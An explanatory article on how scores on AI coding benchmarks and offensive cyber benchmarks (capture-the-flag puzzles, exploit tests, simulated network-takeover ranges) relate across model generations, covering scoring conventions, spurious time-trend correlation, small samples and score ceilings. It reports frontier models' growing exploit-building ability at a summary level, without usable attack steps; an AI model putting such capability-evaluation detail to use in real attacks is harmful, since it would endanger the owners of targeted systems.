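# Cyber and Coding Benchmark Scores Across AI Model Generations: How Closely They Move Together

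## The two kinds of test and what it means for scores to move together

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. AI companies, universities and government institutes run benchmarks on each new large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) to see what it can do and how much it improves on earlier models. Software engineering benchmarks measure whether a model can write or change working code, and cyber benchmarks measure whether it can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

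Scores on both kinds of test have risen over the same few years. In 2023 the best model on the coding test SWE-bench, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, according to *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the same test. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the 2026 model also had much better tools. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, has a set of cyber security puzzles with an expert tier. No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026).

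Whether a new model that writes better code is also better at hacking, and by how much, depends a good deal on which tests are used to measure each skill.

### Cyber tests

The oldest family is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security puzzle borrowed from human competitions. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or server, and contestants solve the puzzle by submitting that string. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four competitions. In one task, a website protects its accounts with a one-time password as well as an ordinary one. The model gets a copy of the site's files and a connection to a running copy of the site, and must get past the login and retrieve the flag. The evaluator compares the submitted string with an answer key and scores the task 1 or 0.

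CTF competitions also provide a natural measure of difficulty, the time the fastest human team needed to solve each task. In Cybench this ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without help, the 2024 models solved no task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks.

Vulnerability benchmarks use known flaws in real software instead of invented puzzles. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' *CyberGym* (2025), for instance, the model receives a written description of a flaw and the program's source code, and must produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. Other vulnerability benchmarks give partial credit. ExploitBench, built from 41 flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, scores a model by how many of 16 levels of increasing control over the program it reaches.

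A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The score is either the average number of steps completed or the share of attempts that complete the attack. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI cautions that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so the result is evidence about attacks on small, weakly defended networks.

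These families don't cover hacking evenly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an article by a research group that collects benchmark results, pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that most of them measure how well a model builds an exploit for a weakness. A rising cyber score therefore mostly means that models are getting better at building exploits. Finding the weakness is a separate skill, and in June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. Only one of the pooled benchmarks focused explicitly on defence.

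### Coding tests

Most tests of repository repair follow the design of SWE-bench. A repository is the full collection of files that make up a software project. Jimenez and colleagues took 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. In a typical task, a user has reported a bug in a project such as the plotting library matplotlib. The model gets the report, which averages about 195 words, and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, which averages 438,000 lines. It must produce a list of edits, called a patch. The original developers' patches changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit.

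A program scores the patch by applying it and running the project's own tests. At least one of these tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, and usually dozens more check whether the patch broke something else. The patch must pass all of them. Harder successors keep this format. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists SWE-bench Pro among the successors that require longer work in more complicated repositories.

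In PortBench, CAISI's porting test, the model receives a command-line tool written in one programming language and must rebuild it in another. CAISI keeps the tasks private, which lowers the risk that a model has seen them in training. It scores them on a continuous scale instead of pass or fail.

In command-line agent tasks, the model operates a computer by typing commands. One task in Terminal-Bench (2025) is to build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, from its source code, and test scripts check the result. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4.1 failed this task because it opened an interactive text editor, could not use it properly, and gave up instead of trying another tool.

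Terminal-Bench, though, covers some security as well as coding. Its launch post lists "addressing cybersecurity vulnerabilities" among the things its tasks cover, and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) includes security among the domains of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. So when Terminal-Bench scores are compared with cyber scores, the two tests share some subject matter.

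### How a score is made

The plainest score is a success rate, the share of tasks that a model solves. But models behave a little differently on every run, so the evaluator has to decide how many attempts to allow and how to count them. The usual notation is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary average over single attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

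$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a task 10% of the time, its pass@1 on that task is 10% and its pass@10 is about 65%. Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in three of ten runs. Those runs give a pass@1 of 30% and a full pass on pass@10, since at least one run succeeded.

A model's pass@1 score does not determine its pass@k score for larger k. Suppose a model averages 10% at pass@1 on a set of tasks. If it has a 10% chance on every task, it scores 65% at pass@10. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, it still scores 10%. This matters because developers and evaluators report cyber scores at different values of k. AISI averages over single attempts. OpenAI runs each of its CTF exercises 16 times and records pass@12, and it reports pass@16 on its cyber ranges. Anthropic has used pass@8 for a benchmark of financial contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.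 Comparing a coding score at pass@1 with a cyber score at pass@16 will make the model look better at hacking than it would if both scores used the same k.

Another condition is the token budget, which caps how many tokens (chunks of text a little shorter than a word on average) a model may read and write on one task. CAISI allowed 500,000 tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and a million on its CTF set, by its own weighted count. AISI allowed up to 50 million on its harder CTF tasks and 100 million on its ranges. A model that runs out of budget scores zero, the same as a model that made no progress on the task.

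The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Terminal-Bench's own scaffold, Terminus, is deliberately minimal and gives the model only a terminal window to which it can send keystrokes. Other scaffolds summarise earlier work when the model's memory fills up, or let the model submit an answer, learn that it is wrong and try again. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' and says differences in instructions, scaffold and budget are a likely cause. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that evaluators should report a curve of scores over a range of budgets and compare successive models only at matched budgets.

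Some evaluators express the result as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. Evaluators estimate the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results on many tasks of different lengths.

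### What it means for two scores to move together

To compare two tests, an evaluator needs scores from the same models on both, which can leave few models to compare. McFadyen and colleagues had scores for six models on SWE-bench Pro and ten on AISI's CTF tasks, but only four models appear in both sets. Four models are enough to show how the standard measure works. The models and scores below are invented.

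| Model | Coding score | Coding rank | Cyber score | Cyber rank | Difference in rank (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4 | 5% | 4 | 0 |
| B | 55% | 3 | 20% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 70% | 2 | 12% | 3 | −1 |
| D | 80% | 1 | 60% | 1 | 0 |

Rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient, written ρ) throws away the scores and keeps only the order. For n models without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

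The squared differences here add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders would give 1, exactly reversed orders would give −1, and unrelated tests would average around 0. But with only four models, two unrelated tests would still give a ρ of 0.8 or higher one time in six.

Epoch AI uses rank correlation to compare benchmarks because scores do not rise in straight lines. Scores on a test can stay near zero for years, rise quickly, and then level off as models approach the maximum. If two tests follow this pattern at different times, they may still rank the models identically, but a measure based on raw scores would show a weaker relationship between them.

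Rank correlation, however, does not measure the size of the differences between scores. Model D's cyber score could fall from 60% to 21% and ρ would stay at 0.8. The coefficient therefore shows whether models that are better at coding are also better at hacking, but not by how much. To measure that, an evaluator needs a scale on which distances are meaningful, such as time horizons, or the gap between a model's actual cyber score and the one predicted from its coding score.

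### Three explanations for one pattern

If the two scores matched closely across thirty real models, part of the reason would be that newer models do better at almost everything. At least three explanations could account for the rest.

Coding and hacking may draw on one underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "deep" world, where a developer can only raise that single ability, which improves the model at everything. AI has sometimes looked like this. When language models first took off, models trained only to predict the next word of web text beat systems that specialists had built for particular language tasks.

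Scores may also move together because the tests overlap in content. A model has to read unfamiliar code both to find a security flaw and to repair a bug, and in Cybench it works through the same kind of command line that coding agents use. Wang and colleagues grant that CyberGym "can be seen as a coding benchmark", although they stress how much its tasks differ from those of SWE-bench. To the extent that the tests overlap, the correlation reflects the same skill measured twice, and it should be stronger between similar tests than between, say, bug repair and an attack across a whole network.

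The remaining explanation is that developers improve coding and security skills at the same time. In what Epoch AI calls the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it in parallel because customers want many abilities. AlphaGo is an extreme case of separate abilities, since it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. In this world, the correlation would break if a developer kept improving coding but stopped training on security tasks.

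Epoch AI concludes that benchmark scores look much the same in the deep and the contingent worlds. It leans slightly towards the contingent one, partly because developers spend so heavily on specialised training data, but concedes that this spending would also make sense if training on one task carried over well to others. It proposes testing models on something unusual that none of them has practised, to see whether the scores still follow general ability. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. For the same reason, if a new model is suddenly good at CTF tasks, outsiders usually can't tell whether it had practised on them.

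The accounts can also all be partly true. More correlation data of the same kind will not distinguish between them, but researchers could do so by training a model on one skill alone and measuring the other, or by comparing pairs of tests that share more content with pairs that share less.

### Coding scores as an early warning

In practice, the relationship between the two kinds of score is mostly useful for prediction. Coding tests such as SWE-bench are public and scored automatically. Cyber ranges are slow to build and expensive to run. Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" can use up to a billion tokens. If coding scores reliably predicted cyber scores, a government institute could track coding scores and run the cyber ranges only on models that score above some threshold. This would help most with open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall after release.

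If coding scores predict cyber scores poorly, each model, and perhaps each version of a model, needs its own cyber tests. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview some weeks apart. The earlier version finished the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported in May 2026 that the newer version finished it in 6 of 10 and also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before.

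Coding scores also need more than a good correlation with cyber scores to serve as an early warning. In the invented table, ρ is 0.8, yet an institute that used coding scores to pick two of the four models for cyber testing would pick C and D and miss B, which has the second-highest cyber score.

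## Why rising scores correlate: release dates, few models and score ceilings

Coding and hacking scores can correlate strongly even if the two skills are unrelated, because both rise over time. The British statistician Udny Yule discussed this problem in his November 1925 presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society, published in the society's journal as *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). In the example plotted in Statpics' *Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014), death rates and marriage figures in England, which both fell from 1866 to 1911, correlate at 0.95.

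### Two unrelated abilities with a correlation of 0.95

Suppose that coding ability and hacking ability both double with each new generation of models and have no other connection. If we measure ability in doublings, generation 1 stands at 1 and generation 8 at 8. A model of generation t then has the scores

$$X_t = t + e_t \qquad\qquad Y_t = t + u_t$$

where X is coding and Y is hacking. The terms e and u are noise, meaning everything that puts a particular model above or below the trend on one test, from the developer's training choices to luck on the day. In this example the two noise terms are independent of each other and have the same variance.

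A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. X and Y share only t, so their covariance is the variance of t. Each of them has a variance equal to the variance of t plus the variance of the noise. That gives

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{trend})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{trend}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Suppose coding and hacking scores both double with each of eight model generations, apart from independent noise. Measured in doublings, the trend in each score has a variance of (8² − 1)/12 = 5.25. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of half a doubling, its variance is 0.25, and the correlation between the two scores is r = 5.25/5.50, or about 0.95. Yet once we know a model's generation, its coding score doesn't help us predict its hacking score.

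The expected correlation depends heavily on how many generations the models span. With the same noise, it is 0.50 for two generations, 0.73 for three and 0.99 for sixteen. It depends much less on whether the two abilities grow at the same speed. If hacking ability doubled only every second generation, the correlation would still be about 0.90.

The raw correlation also changes little with the real relationship between the two skills. Let c be the correlation between the two noise terms, so that c = 1 means a model that beats the trend in coding always beats it by the same amount in hacking. The raw correlation is then (5.25 + 0.25c)/5.50. It ranges only from 0.91 at c = −1, where every model that is unusually good at coding is unusually bad at hacking, to 1.00 at c = 1.

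The capability of real models tracks release date closely enough for this to matter. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a single capability scale from many benchmarks, finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models, and notes that "almost any competent capability measure would pass" such a check. Two otherwise unrelated tests that each tracked release date that closely would correlate with each other at roughly 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.77. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own comparisons between benchmarks. Its scores for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test.

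The same equations also fit the "deep" world described earlier, if t stands for the one general ability behind both tests and e and u are only measurement error. Then r is again 0.95, so steady growth gives the same correlation whether the two skills are identical or unrelated. Only departures from the steady trend can distinguish the two cases. For example, if a model jumps ahead in coding, one can check whether it has also jumped ahead in hacking.

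### Taking the date out

One way to look at the departures is to fit a line through each set of scores against release date, subtract it, and correlate what is left (the residuals). The result is called a partial correlation. With T for the date, it can be calculated from the three ordinary correlations:

$$r_{XY\cdot T} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XT}\,r_{YT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XT}^2)(1-r_{YT}^2)}}$$

In the eight-generation example, each skill correlates with the date at 0.977. Multiplying the two correlations gives 0.955, the same as the raw correlation between the skills, so the partial correlation is zero, as it should be. But the denominator in the partial correlation formula is only about 0.045, which turns small errors in the raw correlation into large ones. If chance had pushed the raw correlation from 0.955 to 0.98, the partial correlation would have been 0.56.

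Two recent studies did something like this for general benchmarks, though neither looked at hacking tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning and language tasks, and removed the effect of model size instead of date. He fitted a curve of score against the number of parameters for each task and then correlated the residuals. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Developers of the leading closed models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the release date. The data were 96 model configurations with scores on all of twelve benchmarks. Before the adjustment, a single underlying factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks had in common. Afterwards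 it accounted for 59.6%. (Zhu had decided beforehand to count a drop of 15 points as a date effect, so the drop of 14.9 points narrowly failed the test.)

In both studies, a good deal of the correlation remained. This is some evidence that benchmark scores have more in common than the effects of release date and parameter count, at least for general tests. It is hard to say how much more, because removing the effect of date also removes real progress. Later models have better data, algorithms and training, and Zhu says that the part of the scores that lines up with the date includes these improvements. If one general ability drives both coding and hacking, and it has grown steadily, then removing the effect of date removes most of the evidence for it. One objection in the discussion of Spanos's *Spurious Correlations* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, is that the choice of which variation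 to remove is "fundamentally a causal distinction", so it can't be made from the data alone.

The fitted trend can also have the wrong shape. Suppose both skills gained half a doubling in each of the first three steps between generations and one and a half doublings in each of the next four. Both would lie above a fitted straight line at the start and end and below it in the middle, and this shared pattern would produce a residual correlation of about 0.6 even if the skills were unrelated. A more flexible curve solves that problem, but each extra parameter uses up information, and eight models provide little.

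Another remedy is to correlate the changes from one of a developer's models to the next. This tests whether models that gained more than usual in coding over their predecessors also gained more than usual in hacking. Using changes removes a steady trend without fitting one. It also works when progress follows a random walk, because each model builds on the chance gains and losses of the last. Subtracting a line can fail in that case. The economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed that two unrelated random walks can correlate highly.

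Using changes between generations adds noise, because each change contains the measurement errors of two scores, which doubles the error variance. Suppose each generation brings an extra gain or loss that is identical in coding and hacking, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and each test adds its own independent error of the same size. The underlying gains correlate perfectly, but the measured changes correlate at only 0.33. Consecutive changes also aren't independent, because they share a score. A lucky result for the third model inflates one change and deflates the next. The method also needs models that have clear predecessors and come out at fairly regular intervals. Models released a year apart will show larger gains on both tests than models released two months apart, which reintroduces the time trend.

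The simplest way to limit the effect of release date is to compare only models released at about the same time. But those models also tend to have more similar true scores, so test error accounts for more of the difference between their measured scores. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same skill, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the tests correlate at 0.94. Among models released together, whose true scores might have a standard deviation of 5 points, they correlate at 0.50.

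In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) split models by period and compared their scores on four older tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The average correlation between tests was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.43 among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer takes the drop as a sign that models have become more specialised, but grants that four models can't confirm it. The drop is hard to interpret because models of more similar ability, or tests close to their maximum score, would also produce it. A correlation can even change sign within a subgroup.

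### What a handful of models can show

All of these remedies leave fewer or noisier data points, and comparisons between coding and cyber tests start with few. Fisher's transformation, a standard method for putting an interval around a correlation, shows how little they can establish. It converts the correlation r to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

because z, unlike r, has an error of roughly constant size. For n models with k variables removed, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − k − 3).

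Suppose an evaluator has eight models, removes the date, and finds a residual correlation of 0.5. Then z is 0.549 and its standard error is 1/√4, or 0.5. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from −0.431 to 1.529. Converted back into correlations, that is −0.41 to 0.91. The data fit a strong link, no link, or a moderate tendency for better coders to be worse hackers. The same residual correlation from larger samples would give these intervals:

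| Models | 95% interval for a residual correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.41 to 0.91 |
| 17 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

An evaluator therefore needs about 17 models before a residual correlation of 0.5 clearly differs from zero. With eight models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.75. McFadyen and colleagues tested four models on both SWE-bench Pro and AISI's puzzles, so n − k − 3 is zero and the formula gives no confidence interval.

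The raw correlation has a much narrower interval, roughly 0.74 to 0.99 for a figure of 0.95 from eight models. But release dates alone can produce a correlation that high, as the example of unrelated skills showed, so the narrow interval isn't evidence that the skills themselves are related.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the models are independent observations, and Krakauer points out that they aren't. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, and train most of them on overlapping collections of internet text. Models from one developer also share staff, training methods and often much of their training data. If one company trains all its models hard on both coding and security, four of its models will lie above the trend on both tests. Those four results are closer to one piece of evidence about the company's priorities than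 to four pieces of evidence for a link between the skills.

A rule of thumb from survey statistics is that n observations in clusters of m, with a correlation of ρ within each cluster, carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Eight models, four each from two developers, with a correlation of 0.5 within each developer, would count as about 3.2 independent models. The rule strictly applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide for correlations.

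Large samples can have the same weakness. Each configuration in Zhu's data is one model at one reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. Zhu's plan included a check with only one row per model, which is worth looking for in any study that reports hundreds of "models".

### How a ceiling hides differences

A test score has a maximum, while ability as such does not. The usual way to connect them is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

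$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, on the same scale. When C equals D, the score is 50%. The slope a sets how sharply the score responds to capability, and it depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. *Domain-specific ECI* describes how Epoch AI uses this curve to combine many benchmarks into one capability figure per model.

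On a test with a = 1, a new model that is 2 units more capable than its predecessor raises the score from 50% to 88% if the predecessor's capability equaled the test's difficulty. If the predecessor was already 3 units above that difficulty, the same gain in capability raises the score from 95% to 99%.

Near a benchmark's score ceiling, chance can hide a gain of 4 points. On a test with 40 independent and equally hard tasks, a model with an expected score of 95% would equal or beat one with an expected score of 99% about one time in four. A model with an expected score of 50% would almost never equal one with an expected score of 88%. Rank correlation doesn't solve this problem, because the order of models near the ceiling is partly luck. If a hacking test has reached its ceiling and a coding test has not, the newest models will seem to improve only at coding.

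One can try to undo the curve by converting each score into log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), which rise linearly with capability. Kearns did this, with a correction for guessing on multiple-choice questions. But the conversion magnifies errors near the top of the scale. On a 40-task test, going from 20 solved tasks to 21 adds 0.10 to the log-odds, while going from 38 to 39 adds 0.72. At 40 out of 40 the log-odds are infinite, so a perfect score only shows that the model's ability is above the range of the test.

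Epoch AI avoids relying on any single test by fitting each model's capability to all its scores at once. It also scales each domain index, including the one for software engineering, to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices for different domains therefore rise together over the long run by construction, which limits their use for comparing skills. They can still show a one-off jump in a single domain.

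A benchmark's true ceiling may also be below 100%, because some tasks are broken or impossible. In its study of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI set the maximum for CyberGym at 95%, since about 5% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities had descriptions too vague to identify them. It set the maximum for ExploitGym, a test with 898 known vulnerabilities, at 65%. The benchmark's developers had estimated that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities allow the level of control the task requires. A raw score of 50% on ExploitGym is therefore about 77% of what is achievable. Adjusting for the ceiling changes a model's position on the curve and how much its successor can improve.

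### Cybench, CyberGym and SWE-bench Verified

Cybench was hard in 2024, when the best model solved 17.5% of its 40 puzzles. Anthropic used it for its first regular cyber evaluation, of Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Mythos Preview, gives later scores on 35 of the puzzles: 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about the best models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are equal on Cybench, but on AISI's simulated company network Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22.

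CyberGym scores neared their ceiling in less than a year. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, reports that the best single model at the benchmark's release in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 17.9%, and that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026. Several companies now claim more than 90%. depthfirst says some of the remaining failures come from the test itself, for example when a model triggers a different bug from the intended one or the description doesn't match the repair. It argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may therefore reflect little difference in real skill. depthfirst builds its own tests, so it has some interest in the industry moving on from CyberGym, but others have reached the same conclusion. Epoch AI suspects that even its 95% maximum is too high and calls the benchmark "essentially saturated". Anthropic dropped CyberGym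 from its September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, "due to saturation".

Epoch AI found that many of the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, which made the two models look closer than they were. Newer tests with more room for higher scores, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap in exploit development.

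The scoring rule also affects how soon scores approach a test's ceiling. In an exploit-writing test in Anthropic's September report, Claude Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 52.4%, a gap of 36 points. Counting every trial that earned at least half credit raises the figures to 90.0% and 87.2%, a gap of less than 3 points. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 98.0% of trials, so even the stricter score can't rise much further.

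SWE-bench Verified, the most widely reported coding benchmark, has a different problem because some of its tasks are faulty. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark were to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation, such as a function name that the task description doesn't specify. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

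That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. CAISI measured 81% for GPT-5.5, so SWE-bench Verified may have little left to measure. Scores can still go higher, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, and traced at least part of this to contamination. A rise near the ceiling may therefore have little to do with coding ability. OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro.

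Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed". It still cites Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems contain errors, which is lower than OpenAI's figures imply. Epoch AI and OpenAI may have counted different things as errors. OpenAI also reviewed only problems that a strong model often failed, so its 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the rest of the test.

SWE-bench Verified scores slowed down in late 2025 while CyberGym scores were still climbing steeply, so a chart of both over that winter would make hacking appear to be improving faster than coding. Part of that difference comes from SWE-bench Verified being closer to its score ceiling.

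### Which models and which tests get compared

Evaluators mostly run cyber tests on the strongest models rather than a random selection, and this changes the correlation in two opposite ways.

Testing only the best model of each period over several years produces something close to a pure time series. It excludes weak models released late and strong models released early, which would help separate ability from release date. This raises the raw correlation and makes its cause harder to identify.

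Among models released at the same time, the same practice pushes the correlation down. Suppose coding and hacking ability are unrelated in such a group, and an institute tests only the half of the models with the highest combined ability. A model that is weak at hacking is included only if it is strong at coding, and vice versa. If the two abilities are normally distributed with equal spread, the correlation among the tested models will be about −0.47. This negative correlation comes from how the models were selected, and the same effect can cancel out a real positive correlation.

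The choice of tests has a similar effect. Evaluators often replace saturated benchmarks with ones that current models still fail. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that several companies have been developing new offensive benchmarks, and quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, on tests meant to last for years that "are saturated in months". A new test usually has scores only for recent models, so it covers a short period and will tend to correlate less with other tests than an old test that evaluators ran on every model since 2023. Epoch AI gives Fiction.liveBench, which has scores only for models released since December 2024, as an example of a test covering a period short enough for some models to rank differently on different tests.

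New tests can also be too hard, which compresses scores at the bottom of the logistic curve. With a = 1, a gain of 2 units can move a score from 0.7% to 4.7%. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark may still differ in hacking ability. If their coding scores differ a great deal, the tie at zero would wrongly suggest that hacking ability doesn't rise with coding ability.

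Replacing tests also leaves gaps in the data. Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks is 42% full overall and 21% full for SWE-bench Verified. *The Price of Intelligence* covered far more models but still found the residual correlations between benchmarks too sparse to analyse for common factors, because different benchmarks cover different models. For coding and cyber tests, the overlap is often smallest among the newest models. OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic no longer reports CyberGym, so an outsider extending an old comparison to the latest models may have to run the tests independently or start again with a new pair of benchmarks.

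## Correlations across many benchmarks

A correlation between coding and hacking scores is hard to interpret unless we know how strongly benchmarks correlate in general. If coding and mathematics scores correlate at 0.7, the same figure for coding and hacking would not show that those two are specially connected. Several research groups have calculated correlations across tables of benchmark scores. Their results give a baseline, but the tables contain very few hacking tests.

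### How strongly two benchmarks usually correlate

Epoch AI sorted benchmarks from its public collection by hand into four categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and other) and calculated the rank correlation for each pair. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI kept a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

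The page that reports these figures gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. Its description of the analysis also swaps the two category figures, which makes benchmarks in different categories appear more correlated than those in the same category. A shorter version in Epoch AI's newsletter gives 15 benchmarks and correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, which is also the more plausible order.

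We might expect hacking scores to correlate with coding scores at about 0.68 if hacking is just another subject, and at about 0.79 if it is a branch of coding. By Fisher's formula, an evaluator would need about 70 models with scores on both tests to distinguish these two correlations. With only five models, the minimum in Epoch AI's matrix, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from −0.43 to 0.98.

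Epoch AI did not remove the effect of release date, so the baseline of 0.68 includes a shared time trend. A correlation between coding and hacking measured over a narrower range of release dates could fall below 0.68 even if the two skills are no less related than other pairs.

Epoch AI also compared each benchmark with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its single score per model, and found a median correlation of 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. This looks like stronger evidence of a common ability than it is, because the ECI uses these same benchmarks as input. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, their plain average correlates with each of them at

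$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}}$$

If 15 tests correlate with one another at r = 0.73, each test's correlation with their average is 0.86. The ECI is more elaborate than an average, but most of the 0.90 correlation with it follows from the 0.73 correlation between tests.

### One dominant factor

Principal component analysis summarises a whole table of benchmark scores at once. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

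For its own analysis, Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It took each model's best result across reasoning settings, converted scores to log-odds, and filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. The first principal component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.29 for the coding test Aider Polyglot, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics problems). None of the twelve benchmarks that make up 80% of the total weight is a hacking test.

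Other groups have also found a dominant factor. *Factor analysis* is closely related to principal component analysis, but Kearns explains that it lets each benchmark have its own error, for example from an unusual answer format, while principal component analysis assumes there is none. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks, using data from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and each benchmark had a loading (its correlation with the factor) above 0.76.

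In a model with one factor, two tests correlate at the product of their loadings. The weakest pair of these ten benchmarks should therefore correlate at 0.58 or more, and a typical pair at about 0.75, close to Epoch AI's median. The same rule gives a better baseline for hacking than an average over all subjects. If a coding test has a loading of 0.9 and a hacking test 0.8, the general factor alone would make them correlate at 0.72. Only a correlation above that would suggest that coding and hacking share something with each other that they don't share with mathematics or science questions.

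Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, expressed the same kind of result as a number of independent dimensions. If component k holds a share p of the variance, the effective dimensionality is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

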